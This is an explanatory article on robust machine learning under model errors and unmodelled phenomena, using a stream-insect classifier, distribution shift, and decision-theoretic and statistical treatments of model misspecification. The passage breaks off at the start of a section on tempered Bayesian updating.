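# Robust machine learning under model errors and unmodelled phenomena

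## How a learned model can fail after deployment

Robust machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to keep systems working acceptably when their description of the world is wrong or incomplete. That description, called the system's *model*, is whatever the system uses, learned or assumed, to predict or act. Engineers usually fit a model to recorded examples, check it on more examples from the same collection, and then use it on data that nobody collected for training or testing. Some of the resulting errors come from things the model represents badly, and others from things it cannot represent at all.

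A vision system for identifying stream insects had both kinds of trouble. Biologists judge the health of a freshwater stream partly by its insects, and the US Environmental Protection Agency surveys three orders of them each year (stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies). Field workers collect the specimens with a kicknet, and laboratory experts then identify each one at least to its genus, which is slow and tedious. A team at Oregon State University that included the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich trained a system to identify the insects from photographs. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) describes a training set of 54 taxonomic groups, covering most of the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies of the Pacific Northwest. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) puts the classifier's accuracy at about 90%, although the team's 2011 benchmark on the 54 groups gave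 74.3%.

### Learning from examples

Each training example is a pair $(x, y)$. Here $x$ is a photograph and $y$ is the name that a taxonomist gave to the insect in it. The *model class* $H$ is the set of models from which the learning method chooses, for instance every possible setting of the weights in a neural network. A *loss* $L(\hat y, y)$ measures how bad it is to predict $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$; the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) picks the model $h$ in $H$ with the lowest average loss on the $N$ training examples:

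$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, this average is the error rate. An earlier version of the insect system handled only nine groups of stonefly larvae. Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues report in *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* that it named 94.5% of test images correctly, an average loss of 0.055.

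A low average loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones. A rich enough model class contains functions that effectively memorise the examples and do badly on anything new, which Dietterich calls the main weakness of ERM. Practitioners therefore penalise complicated models and measure the loss on held-out examples. Lytle and colleagues divided their stonefly specimens at random into three sets, trained on two, tested on the third, and rotated the sets. They had photographed each insect four or five times, and they kept all its pictures in the same set because otherwise the classifier could have scored well by matching test pictures to training pictures of the same insect.

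### What the usual guarantee needs

Let $P$ be the *training distribution*, meaning the probabilities with which each combination of photograph and name turns up in the process that produced the training data. The quantity of real interest is the expected loss on a fresh draw from it:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(h(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody knows $P$. But if every example is an independent draw from $P$, the average loss of a fixed model settles towards $R_P(h)$ as $N$ grows. For a model class with finitely many members and a loss between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a definite margin. Writing $\hat R(h)$ for the average training loss, the following holds for every model in the class at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

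$$|R_P(h) - \hat R(h)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 candidate models, 10,000 independent examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.023, so a model with a 5% error rate in training should have an error rate of at most about 7.3% on new draws from $P$. The margin grows with the number of candidate models and shrinks with more data.

The results so far assume that cases are drawn from $P$. If the deployed system receives cases from a different distribution, $Q$, its expected loss is $R_Q(h)$, an average over different cases or over the same cases with different right answers. Adding examples from $P$ gives a more precise estimate of $R_P(h)$, but does not make the training average converge to $R_Q(h)$. This is why Dietterich writes that learning theory gives guarantees only when the two distributions are equal. A random split like the one for the stoneflies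 gives the training and test data the same distribution by construction, so a good test score gives no information about what happens when the distributions differ.

Theorists have tried to stretch the guarantee by adding terms for the difference. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, review bounds of roughly this shape:

$$R_Q(h) \;\le\; R_P(h) + (\text{change in inputs}) + (\text{change in answers given inputs})$$

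One earlier bound measures the last term as the average gap between the correct answer under $P$ and the correct answer under $Q$ for the same input. Chen and Xia found that this gap can take any value when deployment produces inputs that could never have appeared in training, because the training distribution does not determine a correct answer for them. Their revised bound matches deployment inputs with nearby training inputs and compares the answers within each pair. It works for models and losses that change gradually with their inputs, and estimating it requires labelled data from deployment. For an input far from everything in the training set, such as a photograph of a leaf given to a model trained on photographs of insects, the revised bound is well defined but may be too large to be useful.

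### Ways in which the data can change

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution $p$ and the deployment distribution $q$. Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes and which part stays the same. The formulas below follow *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021).

| Shift | In training | In use | Example |
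|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | $q(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | A classifier of cats and dogs learns from photographs and then meets cartoons. |
| Label shift | $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ | $q(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ | One stonefly becomes far more common in a stream, but each specimen looks as it did before. |
| Y\|X shift (also called concept shift) | $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)\,q(y \mid x)$ | Taxonomists split a genus in two, and old photographs acquire new correct names. |

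The cartoon example comes from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), which adds that covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the outcome.

Label shift can change an error rate even when the classifier and what each kind of insect looks like stay the same. In Lytle and colleagues' nine-group test, the system misclassified 1.8% of images of the stonefly *Yoraperla*, which has a distinctive body shape, and 10.1% of images of *Moselia*. The combined error rate for the two would be 2.6% in a stream with nine *Yoraperla* to every *Moselia*, and 9.3% if the proportions were reversed.

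The categories can overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the usual definition of covariate shift leaves open whether the class proportions also change, so the same change can count as both covariate and label shift. For example, if two kinds of insect never look alike and only their proportions change, the mix of photographs changes too, but the correct name for each photograph stays the same.

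Y|X shift is the most damaging in principle, because it may be undetectable from the inputs. If every probability $p(y \mid x)$ in a two-class task became $1 - p(y \mid x)$, the inputs would look the same, but the best classifier for the old task would be the worst possible one for the new task.

Standard methods exist for adapting to some of these shifts, but Dietterich limits them to changes that introduce no new classes, and the stream samples did introduce new classes.

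### Confused stoneflies and misfiled leaves

*Calineuria californica* and *Doroneuria baumanni* are stoneflies of the same family that look much alike from above. In a test by Lytle and colleagues, 1,024 images showed one or the other. The system misidentified 11 *Calineuria* images as *Doroneuria* and 10 *Doroneuria* images as *Calineuria*. This is a good score for a hard task, since 26 graduate students and faculty members averaged 78.6% on the same pair after studying 50 labelled pictures. The pictures, all taken from above, leave out many of the features that experts normally use. Still, both species were on the system's list of possible answers. More examples or another camera angle might well have reduced the confusion.

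When the Oregon State group considered using the 54-group classifier on real kicknet samples, they realised that the net also brings up leaves, twigs, and other species of bugs and worms. They had used discriminative training, which learns the boundaries between the known groups and usually gives higher accuracy than learning what each group looks like. Those boundaries assign every possible image to one of the 54 groups, so the classifier would have to give a leaf the name of an insect, however accurate it was on the groups it knew.

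The group could not have extended the list to cover everything, either. Dietterich counts about 1,200 species of freshwater insects in the United States and 76,000 worldwide, and the list would also have needed to include leaves and rubbish. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that some 90% of the Earth's species are completely unknown. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) notes that a classifier that labels new species as known ones leads to incorrect scientific conclusions from the survey.

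Letting the system abstain when its confidence is low can catch some strange objects, since Dietterich found that they sometimes land near the boundaries between groups. It can miss others because the classifier's confidence only compares the known groups with one another. If a twig looks much more like one of the 54 groups than like the other 53, the classifier can assign it to that group with high confidence. Liu and colleagues observe that such cases are easy to construct.

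Judging a rejection rule requires counting two kinds of error: rejecting insects that belong to the 54 groups and accepting objects that do not. A stricter threshold increases the first and reduces the second. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the two percentages are equal, and for the 54-group system it was above 20%. Dietterich judged that unacceptably high and later called the 20% figure a "simple estimate" dating from 2011.

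The effect of a 20% error rate on a survey depends on how much of the sample consists of insects from the 54 groups. Suppose the net brings up 1,000 objects, of which 800 are such insects. The rule discards 160 of them and accepts 40 of the 200 other objects, so about 6% of what it keeps comes from outside the 54 groups. If only half of the objects are insects from the 54 groups, that share rises to 20%. Neither figure includes mistakes among the 54 groups.

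The more detailed published measurements come from the nine-group experiment. Lytle and colleagues added images of ten common invertebrates that were missing from the training set, and built a separate probability model to decide whether an image showed any of the nine stoneflies. The equal error rates over three rounds of testing were 20.6%, 20.1% and 23.2%. The system accepted the foreign animals as stoneflies in 240 of 1,047 trials, classifying 68 as *Zapada* and one as *Moselia*. In a survey based on counts, such uneven errors would make some species look more common than they are. A stricter threshold removed 89.8% of the foreign images but also 38.9% of the stoneflies. All ten added groups were animals, so the experiment did not directly test leaves.

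Rejection also raised accuracy from 94.5% to 96.4% on the stonefly images that the system kept, probably because the rule also discarded many poor photographs and specimens that were hard to identify. A rejected image might therefore show an unknown species or a badly lit *Calineuria*, and someone has to examine the specimen under a microscope to find out which.

Newer neural networks still have this problem. Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues (2025), in *AquaMonitor*, photographed 43,189 invertebrates from two years of routine lake monitoring in Finland. Their best models reached 98.8% accuracy when they pooled the years and kept only the 42 groups with at least 50 specimens each. When they trained on all the 2021 data and tested on 2022, the best result was 88.2% on the 85 groups present in both years. We cannot attribute the whole drop to distribution shift, because the second test also includes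 many very rare groups; 63 groups in the collection have fewer than five specimens. The losses were very uneven across groups. In the 2022 test, the model recognised about 10% of the midges of the subfamily Tanypodinae, against 97% in the pooled test, and none of the 86 specimens labelled *Cloeon*, a genus of mayflies.

The 2022 samples also contained 24 groups that were absent from the training data. The best detector ranked a random specimen from these groups as more unfamiliar than a random specimen from a known group 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 72 of the 18,279 test specimens came from the new groups, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

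## The difference between model errors and unmodelled phenomena

A stonefly mistaken for its near relative and a leaf recorded as an insect are both wrong answers, but they need different repairs. Dietterich took up this difference in his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He was concerned with uses such as self-driving cars, robotic surgery and autonomous weapons, where a mistake can kill people, and he listed five things that such a system has to withstand:

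- mistakes by its human operators
- badly stated goals, such as an order to reach the airport as soon as possible, which a self-driving car might obey by injuring pedestrians
- cyberattacks
- errors in its model of the world
- aspects of the world that its model leaves out

In his address, Dietterich matched model errors with "known unknowns", uncertain things that a computer can reason about explicitly. A robot's position is an example, because the software has a variable for it and can plan for a range of values. He matched unmodelled phenomena with "unknown unknowns", which have no variable or category in the model, so no calculation takes them into account. These interested him most because they would remain even if engineers dealt with everything else.

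He also used these terms to divide the history of AI into periods. Until about 1984, researchers worked mostly on "known knowns" such as chess and theorem proving, where the program has the complete rules and the only uncertainty comes from unfinished calculation. From about 1980 they took on problems like medical diagnosis, and used probabilities to describe what the program could not observe. Dietterich believed that a third period had begun, in which systems would have to act sensibly when they encountered something outside their probability models.

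### Why every model leaves something out

Models contain errors and, less obviously, must also leave some phenomena out. Dietterich argued that a complete model is impossible, and would be undesirable even if it were possible.

AI researchers found that they could not write down in logic everything a program must know before it acts. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy described the *qualification problem*, which is that nobody can list all the conditions that must hold for an action to succeed. To cross a river in a rowboat, you need unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and someone can always think of another requirement. Dietterich's example is a car engine, which needs fuel, a charged battery, working parts and no potato in the tail pipe.

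Programmers cannot just add exceptions to a logical rule as they come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that in classical logic a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Suppose the rule is that a car with fuel and a good battery starts. The program deduces that this car will start, and if it is then told that a potato in the tailpipe has stopped the engine, the two statements contradict each other. McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, lets a program assume that the obstacles it can find are the only ones, and drop the conclusion if it is told of another. The program can then act on an incomplete list of obstacles, but its conclusion will still be wrong if something missing from the list stops the car.

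The *ramification problem* is the same difficulty applied to an action's consequences, since nobody can list them all. Moving a cup normally changes its location but not its colour, yet moving it into a pot of paint changes both.

Dietterich's reason for not wanting a complete model is the amount of data it would take to learn one. He summarised the theory of machine learning roughly as follows:

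$$\text{error rate} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{model complexity}}{\text{training data size}}$$

A full table of probabilities for 10 yes-or-no variables has $2^{10}-1 = 1{,}023$ free entries, and a table for 20 has 1,048,575. If we measure complexity by the number of entries, the larger table needs about a thousand times as much data for the same error rate. Designers avoid such tables by assuming that most variables do not directly influence one another, but any of these assumptions may be wrong. The formula relating complexity to data fits modern neural networks poorly, since many of them predict new cases well despite having more adjustable weights than training examples. The argument from data is therefore weaker than it looked in 2016. The qualification problem is as hard as before, because extra data helps only with conditions that occur in the data.

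### What designers know and what a system can represent

In a 2024 talk, Dietterich drew the distinction as a set of nested regions. The insect classifier provides an example of each region.

| Region | What it contains | In the insect survey |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The situations that the system has to handle to do its job | Telling 54 groups of insects apart |
| Modelled universe | Whatever the system's categories and features can represent | The same 54 groups |
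| Known universe | Whatever the designers know about | Leaves, twigs, and insects outside the 54 groups |
| Possible universe | Everything else that could turn up, presumably without limit | Species that nobody has described |

What Dietterich calls a narrow AI system models only what its task requires. For example, a classifier trained to separate 54 groups learns only the features that separate them.

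The table also shows that "unknown unknown" is a slightly misleading name. Leaves were unknown only to the classifier. The Oregon State group knew about them and could have photographed some, whereas nobody could have collected chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients in 2018. Dietterich mentions COVID-19 as an example of novelty. He also mentions the Onewheel, a motorised board that a self-driving car may meet on the road, and changes in the machine itself, such as a flat tyre.

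Dietterich thinks foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data, make the modelled universe nearly as large as the known one. A Onewheel would still be new to a model trained before its invention, but the model should have features that can describe it and tell it apart from familiar objects. He adds that the knowledge such models learn may be unreliable. Where it is, broad training replaces unmodelled phenomena with model errors.

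### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Decision theorists, who study how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, instead base their main distinction on whether the truth is among the models under consideration. The master's thesis *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) adopts three terms from earlier work by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. A 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg illustrates them. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and someone draws one ball at random.

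- *Risk* is the uncertainty that remains when you know the right probabilities. If you knew that the urn held 30 balls of each colour, you would still not know which colour would come out.
- *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which of your models is right, on the assumption that one of them is. There are 61 possible mixtures of black and yellow, and the urn contains one of them.
- *Misspecification* is the possibility that none of your models is right. Whoever filled the urn may have miscounted and put in 40 red balls.

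Ellsberg argued that a sensible person might prefer to bet on red over black, and on "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities justifies both choices, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. A cautious rule called *max-min*, which values each bet by its worst result over all the models, justifies both. Red wins with probability 1/3 in every mixture, while black's probability could be 0. "Black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 in every mixture, while the probability of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3.

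Max-min guards against all 61 mixtures but not against any other, such as the miscounted urn with 40 red balls. In Dietterich's terms, that misspecification is a model error, because the model includes red balls but gives them the wrong probability. "Misspecification" therefore covers much that Dietterich would class as known unknowns.

### Choosing when every model may be wrong

Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derived a rule for someone who has a set of models, takes them seriously and still suspects that all of them are wrong. The rule gives each option $f$ the value

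$$V(f) = \min_{p \in \Delta}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] \;+\; \min_{q \in Q} c(p,q) \,\Big]$$

and recommends the option with the highest value. Its parts are as follows:

- $f$ leads to some consequence in each possible state of the world, and $u(f)$ is the utility of that consequence.
- $Q$ is the set of *structured models*, the ones that the decision maker has substantive reasons to use. For someone setting climate policy, they are the existing climate models.
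- $\Delta$ is the set of all probability distributions over the states. Those outside $Q$ are *unstructured models*. No theory supports them, and they are there to test what happens if the structured models are off.
- $\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]$ is the option's expected utility if $p$ is the truth.
- $c(p,q)$ is a penalty for moving from the structured model $q$ to the distribution $p$. It is zero only when the two are the same, so the inner minimum measures how far $p$ is from the nearest structured model.

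The outer minimum can be read as the choice of an opponent who picks $p$ to make the option look as bad as possible. The penalty is added to the option's score, so a far-fetched $p$ helps the opponent little. If every distribution outside $Q$ carries an infinite penalty, the opponent must choose from $Q$ and the rule becomes max-min. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a max-min decision maker *misspecification neutral*, meaning that such a person may know that the models are wrong but chooses as if one of them were right.

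The rule follows from assumptions about reasonable choice. One option clearly beats another if it scores higher under every structured model, after allowing for misspecification. Often the models disagree, so neither option clearly wins. An axiom called caution then favours a guaranteed outcome over an uncertain option, unless the uncertain option is clearly at least as good. Because of this axiom, the rule judges each option by its score under the most pessimistic structured model. People who find this too pessimistic can drop the axiom and, for instance, average over the structured models instead.

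### A worked case

The most convenient penalty is a multiple $\lambda$ of *relative entropy*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$c(p,q) = \lambda\, R(p\|q), \qquad R(p\|q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, brought ideas of this kind into statistical decision theory from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines whose equations are only approximately right. With this penalty the search over all distributions has a closed-form solution, and the value depends only on the structured models:

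$$V(f) = \min_{q \in Q}\; -\lambda \ln \sum_i q_i\, e^{-u_i/\lambda}$$

Take a single structured model, which gives a good state probability 0.9 and a bad state probability 0.1. The option has utility 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, so its expected utility is 9. With $\lambda = 5$ its value falls to

$$-5 \ln\left(0.9\,e^{-2} + 0.1\right) = -5 \ln(0.2218) \approx 7.53$$

The opponent does best by multiplying each probability by $e^{-u_i/\lambda}$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This raises the probability of the bad state from 10% to about 45%. Expected utility drops to 5.49, and the penalty adds back 2.04, for a total of 7.53. Someone offered a guaranteed utility of 8 instead would refuse it if they trusted the model, but accept it under the new rule.

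A larger $\lambda$ penalizes departures from the model more heavily and so represents less fear that the model is wrong. At $\lambda = 50$ the option is worth 8.91, and at $\lambda = 1$ only 2.30. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a measure of the decision maker's attitude, but the formula doesn't show which value suits a given problem, which is a serious gap in practice. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if we allow for too many ways a model could be wrong, we may have little of value to say about the decision.

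Adding a second structured model separates fear of misspecification from ambiguity. Suppose it gives the two states probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Under max-min, the option's value is 8, its expected utility under the worse model. The full rule with $\lambda = 5$ gives 5.88, because the opponent now starts from that worse model and then moves away from it.

### Events to which the model gives probability zero

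If we add a third state to the single-model example, a catastrophe with utility −1,000 to which the model gives probability zero, the sum in the formula gains the term $0 \times e^{200} = 0$, and the option is still worth 7.53. The catastrophe does not change the option's value because relative entropy contains the ratio $p_i/q_i$, which makes the penalty infinite for any positive $p_i$ when $q_i$ is zero.

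The same thing happens when a method replaces the penalty with a fixed limit and guards against every distribution within relative entropy $\rho$ of the reference model, a collection called an ambiguity set. Suppose the reference probabilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the losses are (0, 0, 100). For any finite $\rho$, every distribution in the set gives the third outcome probability zero, so the worst-case expected loss is 0. If the set instead lets up to 5% of the probability move to any listed outcome, the worst-case expected loss is $0.05 \times 100 = 5$.

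Giving an outcome a tiny probability has a very different effect from giving it zero. If the reference model gives the third outcome one chance in a million, a limit of $\rho \approx 0.49$ is enough to include a distribution that gives it 5%. At one chance in a trillion, the limit must be about 1.18. A designer can therefore restore much of the protection by giving every listed outcome some small probability, but the result then depends on a probability that may have little evidence behind it.

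The infinite penalty follows from the axiom that the decision maker must be indifferent between two options if they have the same consequences with probability one under every structured model. The decision maker must then treat two options as equal if they differ only in a state that has probability zero under all these models, even if one option is fatal in that state. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that we can drop this axiom and keep the general form of the rule. The penalty can then be finite for states that have probability zero under every structured model.

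No choice of penalty helps with an outcome that is missing from the list. The set $\Delta$ contains distributions over the listed states, and an average of listed losses can never exceed the largest of them. If the third outcome is absent and the two remaining losses are both 0, the worst case is 0 under the entropy limit and also when 5% of the probability moves freely. Ellsberg's urn gives an example of each situation:

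| What the urn holds | Decision theorists' term | Dietterich's term | Does the relative-entropy rule allow for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 red, 20 black, 40 yellow | Ambiguity | Model error | Yes, without penalty |
| 40 red, 25 black, 25 yellow | Misspecification | Model error | Yes, with a penalty |
| Some white balls, when white is on the list with probability zero | Misspecification | Model error | No |
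| Some white balls, when white is not on the list | None, because the theory takes the list as given | Unmodelled phenomenon | No |

### How well the distinction holds up

Whether something counts as a model error or an unmodelled phenomenon depends on how the system represents the world. When a classifier with categories for only 54 insect groups calls a leaf a caddisfly, the leaf is an unmodelled phenomenon. If the designers add "leaf" as a 55th category and the classifier still calls the same leaf a caddisfly, the mistake is a model error.

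The distinction also blurs when the model leaves out a cause but includes its effect. Suppose a model predicts whether a car will start from $x$, its fuel and battery readings, and has no variable $z$ for a blocked tail pipe. The true probability is still an average over blocked and clear pipes:

$$p(\text{starts} \mid x) = \sum_z p(\text{starts} \mid x, z)\; p(z \mid x)$$

Suppose a car with good readings starts 98% of the time when its tail pipe is clear and never when it is blocked. If pipes are blocked one morning in a thousand, the model learns a probability of about 97.9%, which is correct, although the model has no variable for tail pipes. Then a prankster moves into the street and blocks the pipe every other morning, and the true probability falls to 49%. This is a Y|X shift in the data, and a driver who had allowed for a probability much lower than 97.9% would have some protection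 without having thought of blocked pipes. Worst-case methods can therefore guard against unmodelled causes if the model includes the outcome and the method allows for a large enough error. If the blockage also let exhaust fumes into the cabin, a model whose only outcomes are "starts" and "does not start" would not help the driver guard against them.

Adding a category called "other" to a model's list of possibilities gives the unexpected a probability, but the designer must still decide what loss to assign it. If "other" has a probability of 5% and an assumed loss of 10, it contributes 0.5 to the expected loss. If the actual loss is 1,000, the true contribution is 50. No change to the probability can produce that figure, because the model's loss for "other" is at most 10. A classifier also has to learn "other" from examples, and people can only supply examples of things they have thought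 of, so one trained on leaves and twigs may not be prepared for a plastic bead.

Dietterich's known unknowns have a variable and a margin of error, but the margin can be wrong without anyone knowing it. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of machine learning in physics, give the example of surveys that estimate the distances of galaxies from their colours. Astronomers know that these estimates are imprecise, and they calibrate them on a smaller sample with accurate distances. If bright, nearby galaxies are over-represented in that sample, the estimates are biased and their margin of error is wrong, which may go unnoticed.

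In science, unmodelled phenomena often become part of the model. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recall the two teams that set out in the 1990s to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down, and found in 1998 that it was speeding up. Their model had no cosmological constant, the term that can produce such an acceleration. Once cosmologists had added it, they could estimate its size, with error bars, like any other parameter.

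Fauriat (2026) makes a stronger claim in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, an article whose prose he says a language model generated. He argues that whatever lies outside a model's specification does not widen its error bars, because it does not appear in the calculation. He illustrates this with the old story of a turkey that grows more confident with every morning's feeding and is most confident just before it is killed for the holiday. He adds that any formal method for dealing with such omissions would need its own specification, which would also omit things. The mathematics above supports this last point, since even a rule that considers every distribution in $\Delta$ has to start from a list of states.

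But an unmodelled phenomenon can have detectable effects on quantities that the model includes. The supernova teams had no term for acceleration, yet their measurements did not fit a slowing universe. The misfit did not identify the cause, and the teams had to examine dust, calibration and selection bias before physicists accepted the new explanation. The turkey gets no such warning, because its data fit its model perfectly until the last day. The amount of warning in the data varies from case to case, and Fauriat's argument does not show that there is never any.

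Recent papers define misspecification in two quite different ways. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues call a model class misspecified if it does not contain the process that produced the data, including that process's causal structure. Under this definition, a model can match every observation and still be misspecified, so no test can confirm that a model is correct. Formenti treats ambiguity and misspecification as two stances people can take towards their own models. Someone who takes the ambiguity stance is committed to the view that enough further evidence would lead them to one of the models in their set, while someone who takes the misspecification stance uses the same set without that commitment.

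On Formenti's reading, choices reveal the stance. For example, all 61 models of Ellsberg's urn give a red ball the same probability, so someone who trusts the set values a bet on red, with utility 10 for a win and 0 for a loss, at 3.33. Someone who uses the relative-entropy rule with $\lambda = 5$ values it at only 1.70, entirely because of doubt about the count of 30 red balls. An observer would need to compare this bet with a lottery whose odds are beyond doubt, because a strong dislike of risk can produce the same low value. The definition suits people better than machines, because a classifier that must always pick one of 54 groups shows complete trust in its list even if the people who built it have none.

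## Estimation when no model in the class is correct

People often fit a model from a class even when they doubt that any model in it is correct, because they need an answer. The model they get depends on how the fitting method measures closeness to the truth. Maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating, the two most common methods, use relative entropy, which was also the penalty in the decision rule above.

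### The closest member of the class

Suppose the data $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are independent draws from a distribution $g$, and the model class contains a distribution $p_\theta$ for each value of a parameter $\theta$. Maximum likelihood picks the $\theta$ with the highest average of $\log p_\theta(y_i)$. As $n$ grows, this average settles towards its expected value, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_g[\log p_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}_g[\log g(y)] - R(g\|p_\theta)$$

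Only the relative entropy $R(g\|p_\theta)$ depends on $\theta$, so the highest likelihood goes with the lowest relative entropy, and the estimate converges to

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta R(g\|p_\theta)$$

$\theta^*$ is the true parameter if $g$ is in the class; otherwise, statisticians call it the *pseudo-true* parameter. For example, if the class consists of all normal distributions, the closest member has the same mean and variance as $g$, whatever the shape of $g$. Halbert White gave the standard treatment in 1982.

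Bayesian updating starts from a prior $\pi(\theta)$ and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a posterior:

$$\pi(\theta \mid y) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^n p_\theta(y_i)$$

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the same closest member. More data usually makes up for a badly chosen prior but, as Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, generally not for a badly chosen likelihood.

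### Why the usual standard errors are wrong

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary from one sample to the next. The usual formula takes it from the curvature of the log-likelihood, which is valid only if the model is correct. Write $\ell(\theta, y) = -\log p_\theta(y)$, let $J$ be the expected second derivative of $\ell$ at $\theta^*$, and let $K$ be the variance of its first derivative there. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is approximately

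$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, J^{-1} K J^{-1}$$

This is called the *sandwich* formula because $K$ sits between two copies of $J^{-1}$. When the model is correct, $K = J$ and the formula reduces to the usual $J^{-1}/n$. Otherwise $K$ and $J$ generally differ, but we can estimate both from the data.

Suppose a biologist counts one kind of insect in 100 net samples and fits a Poisson distribution, whose variance must equal its mean. The real counts have mean 4 but variance 12, because the insects cluster. The fitted mean still converges to the true mean, 4. With $J = 1/4$ and $K = 3/4$, the sandwich variance is $12/100$, so the standard error is 0.35, while the usual formula gives 0.20. A nominal 95% interval based on the usual formula would contain the true mean only about 74% of the time.

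Bayesian intervals have the same fault, because the posterior variance also approaches $J^{-1}/n$. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) simulated regressions in which the noise depended on one of the inputs but the model assumed constant noise. The Bayesian 95% regions contained the true coefficients in 81% of runs with 100 observations and 77% of runs with 1,000.

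The sandwich formula corrects the margin around $\theta^*$ but does not make $p_{\theta^*}$ a good description of the data. If the insect counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for clustered counts, 11% of the nets are empty. The figure under the closest Poisson distribution is 1.8%, however many nets the biologist examines.

### When the closest model is a bad choice

In his address, Dietterich warned that optimisation assumes its objective is correct. Relative entropy is the wrong objective for many tasks. The quantity $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so a few outcomes that a model gives tiny probabilities can outweigh all the outcomes it predicts well.

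Suppose a class contains two classifiers, each choosing between two names. Classifier A always gives the right name a probability of 0.4. Classifier B gives it 0.999 in 90% of cases and one in a million in the rest. If we predict the name that each classifier gives the higher probability, A is always wrong and B is wrong 10% of the time. Yet the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right name, is 0.92 for A and 1.38 for B, so with enough data both maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating select A.

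Bayesian updating can also produce high confidence in a model without good reason. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider two models of a coin, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with 80%, and give them equal prior probability. The real coin is fair, so the two models are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% model by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. A fair coin tossed 100 times produces odds at least this extreme, in favour of one model or the other, about 37% of the time.

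In this example, the problem disappears if the class includes every probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Regression models are harder to repair in this way because the class would have to contain every mixture of its members, which is impractical.

### Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment

Grünwald and van Ommen then showed that similar trouble can arise in ordinary linear regression. They used 51 nested models with 0 to 50 input variables. Each model assumed normal noise with the same variance everywhere. The true outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise.

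In the correct-model version of the experiment, the noise had a constant variance of 1/40. In the wrong-model version, a fair coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On tails, the inputs were drawn as before and the noise variance was doubled to 1/20. On heads, all the inputs and the outcome were set to exactly zero. About half of the points therefore lay exactly on the true regression line and seemed very easy to fit. The model class still contained the true line, and the model closest to the true distribution was the four-input model with that line and the correct average noise variance.

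Standard Bayesian inference did very well when the model was correct, but when it was wrong, the posterior moved to models with far too many inputs. Up to about 100 observations, the expected squared error was roughly three times that of the best model, and the method also underestimated its own error. It eventually recovered, but took more observations to do so when the largest model had 100 inputs than when it had 50. This suggests that it would never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited, although the experiment cannot prove that. Theorems like Berk's need stronger conditions when the model is wrong than when it is right, and this regression shows how inference can fail when those conditions don't hold.

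The cause is averaging. A regression with many uncertain coefficients gives precise predictions where all inputs are zero and vague ones elsewhere. An average over many such regressions therefore matches data with no noise at zero and a lot of noise elsewhere, which no single model in the class can do. The average does well on $-\log p$, the measure that Bayesian updating is based on, but predicts the outcome itself poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*.

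They admit choosing the data to cause trouble and leave open how often real data behave this way. One standard prior worked quite well until they increased the share of easy points. Several other common ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is *tempering*, which raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

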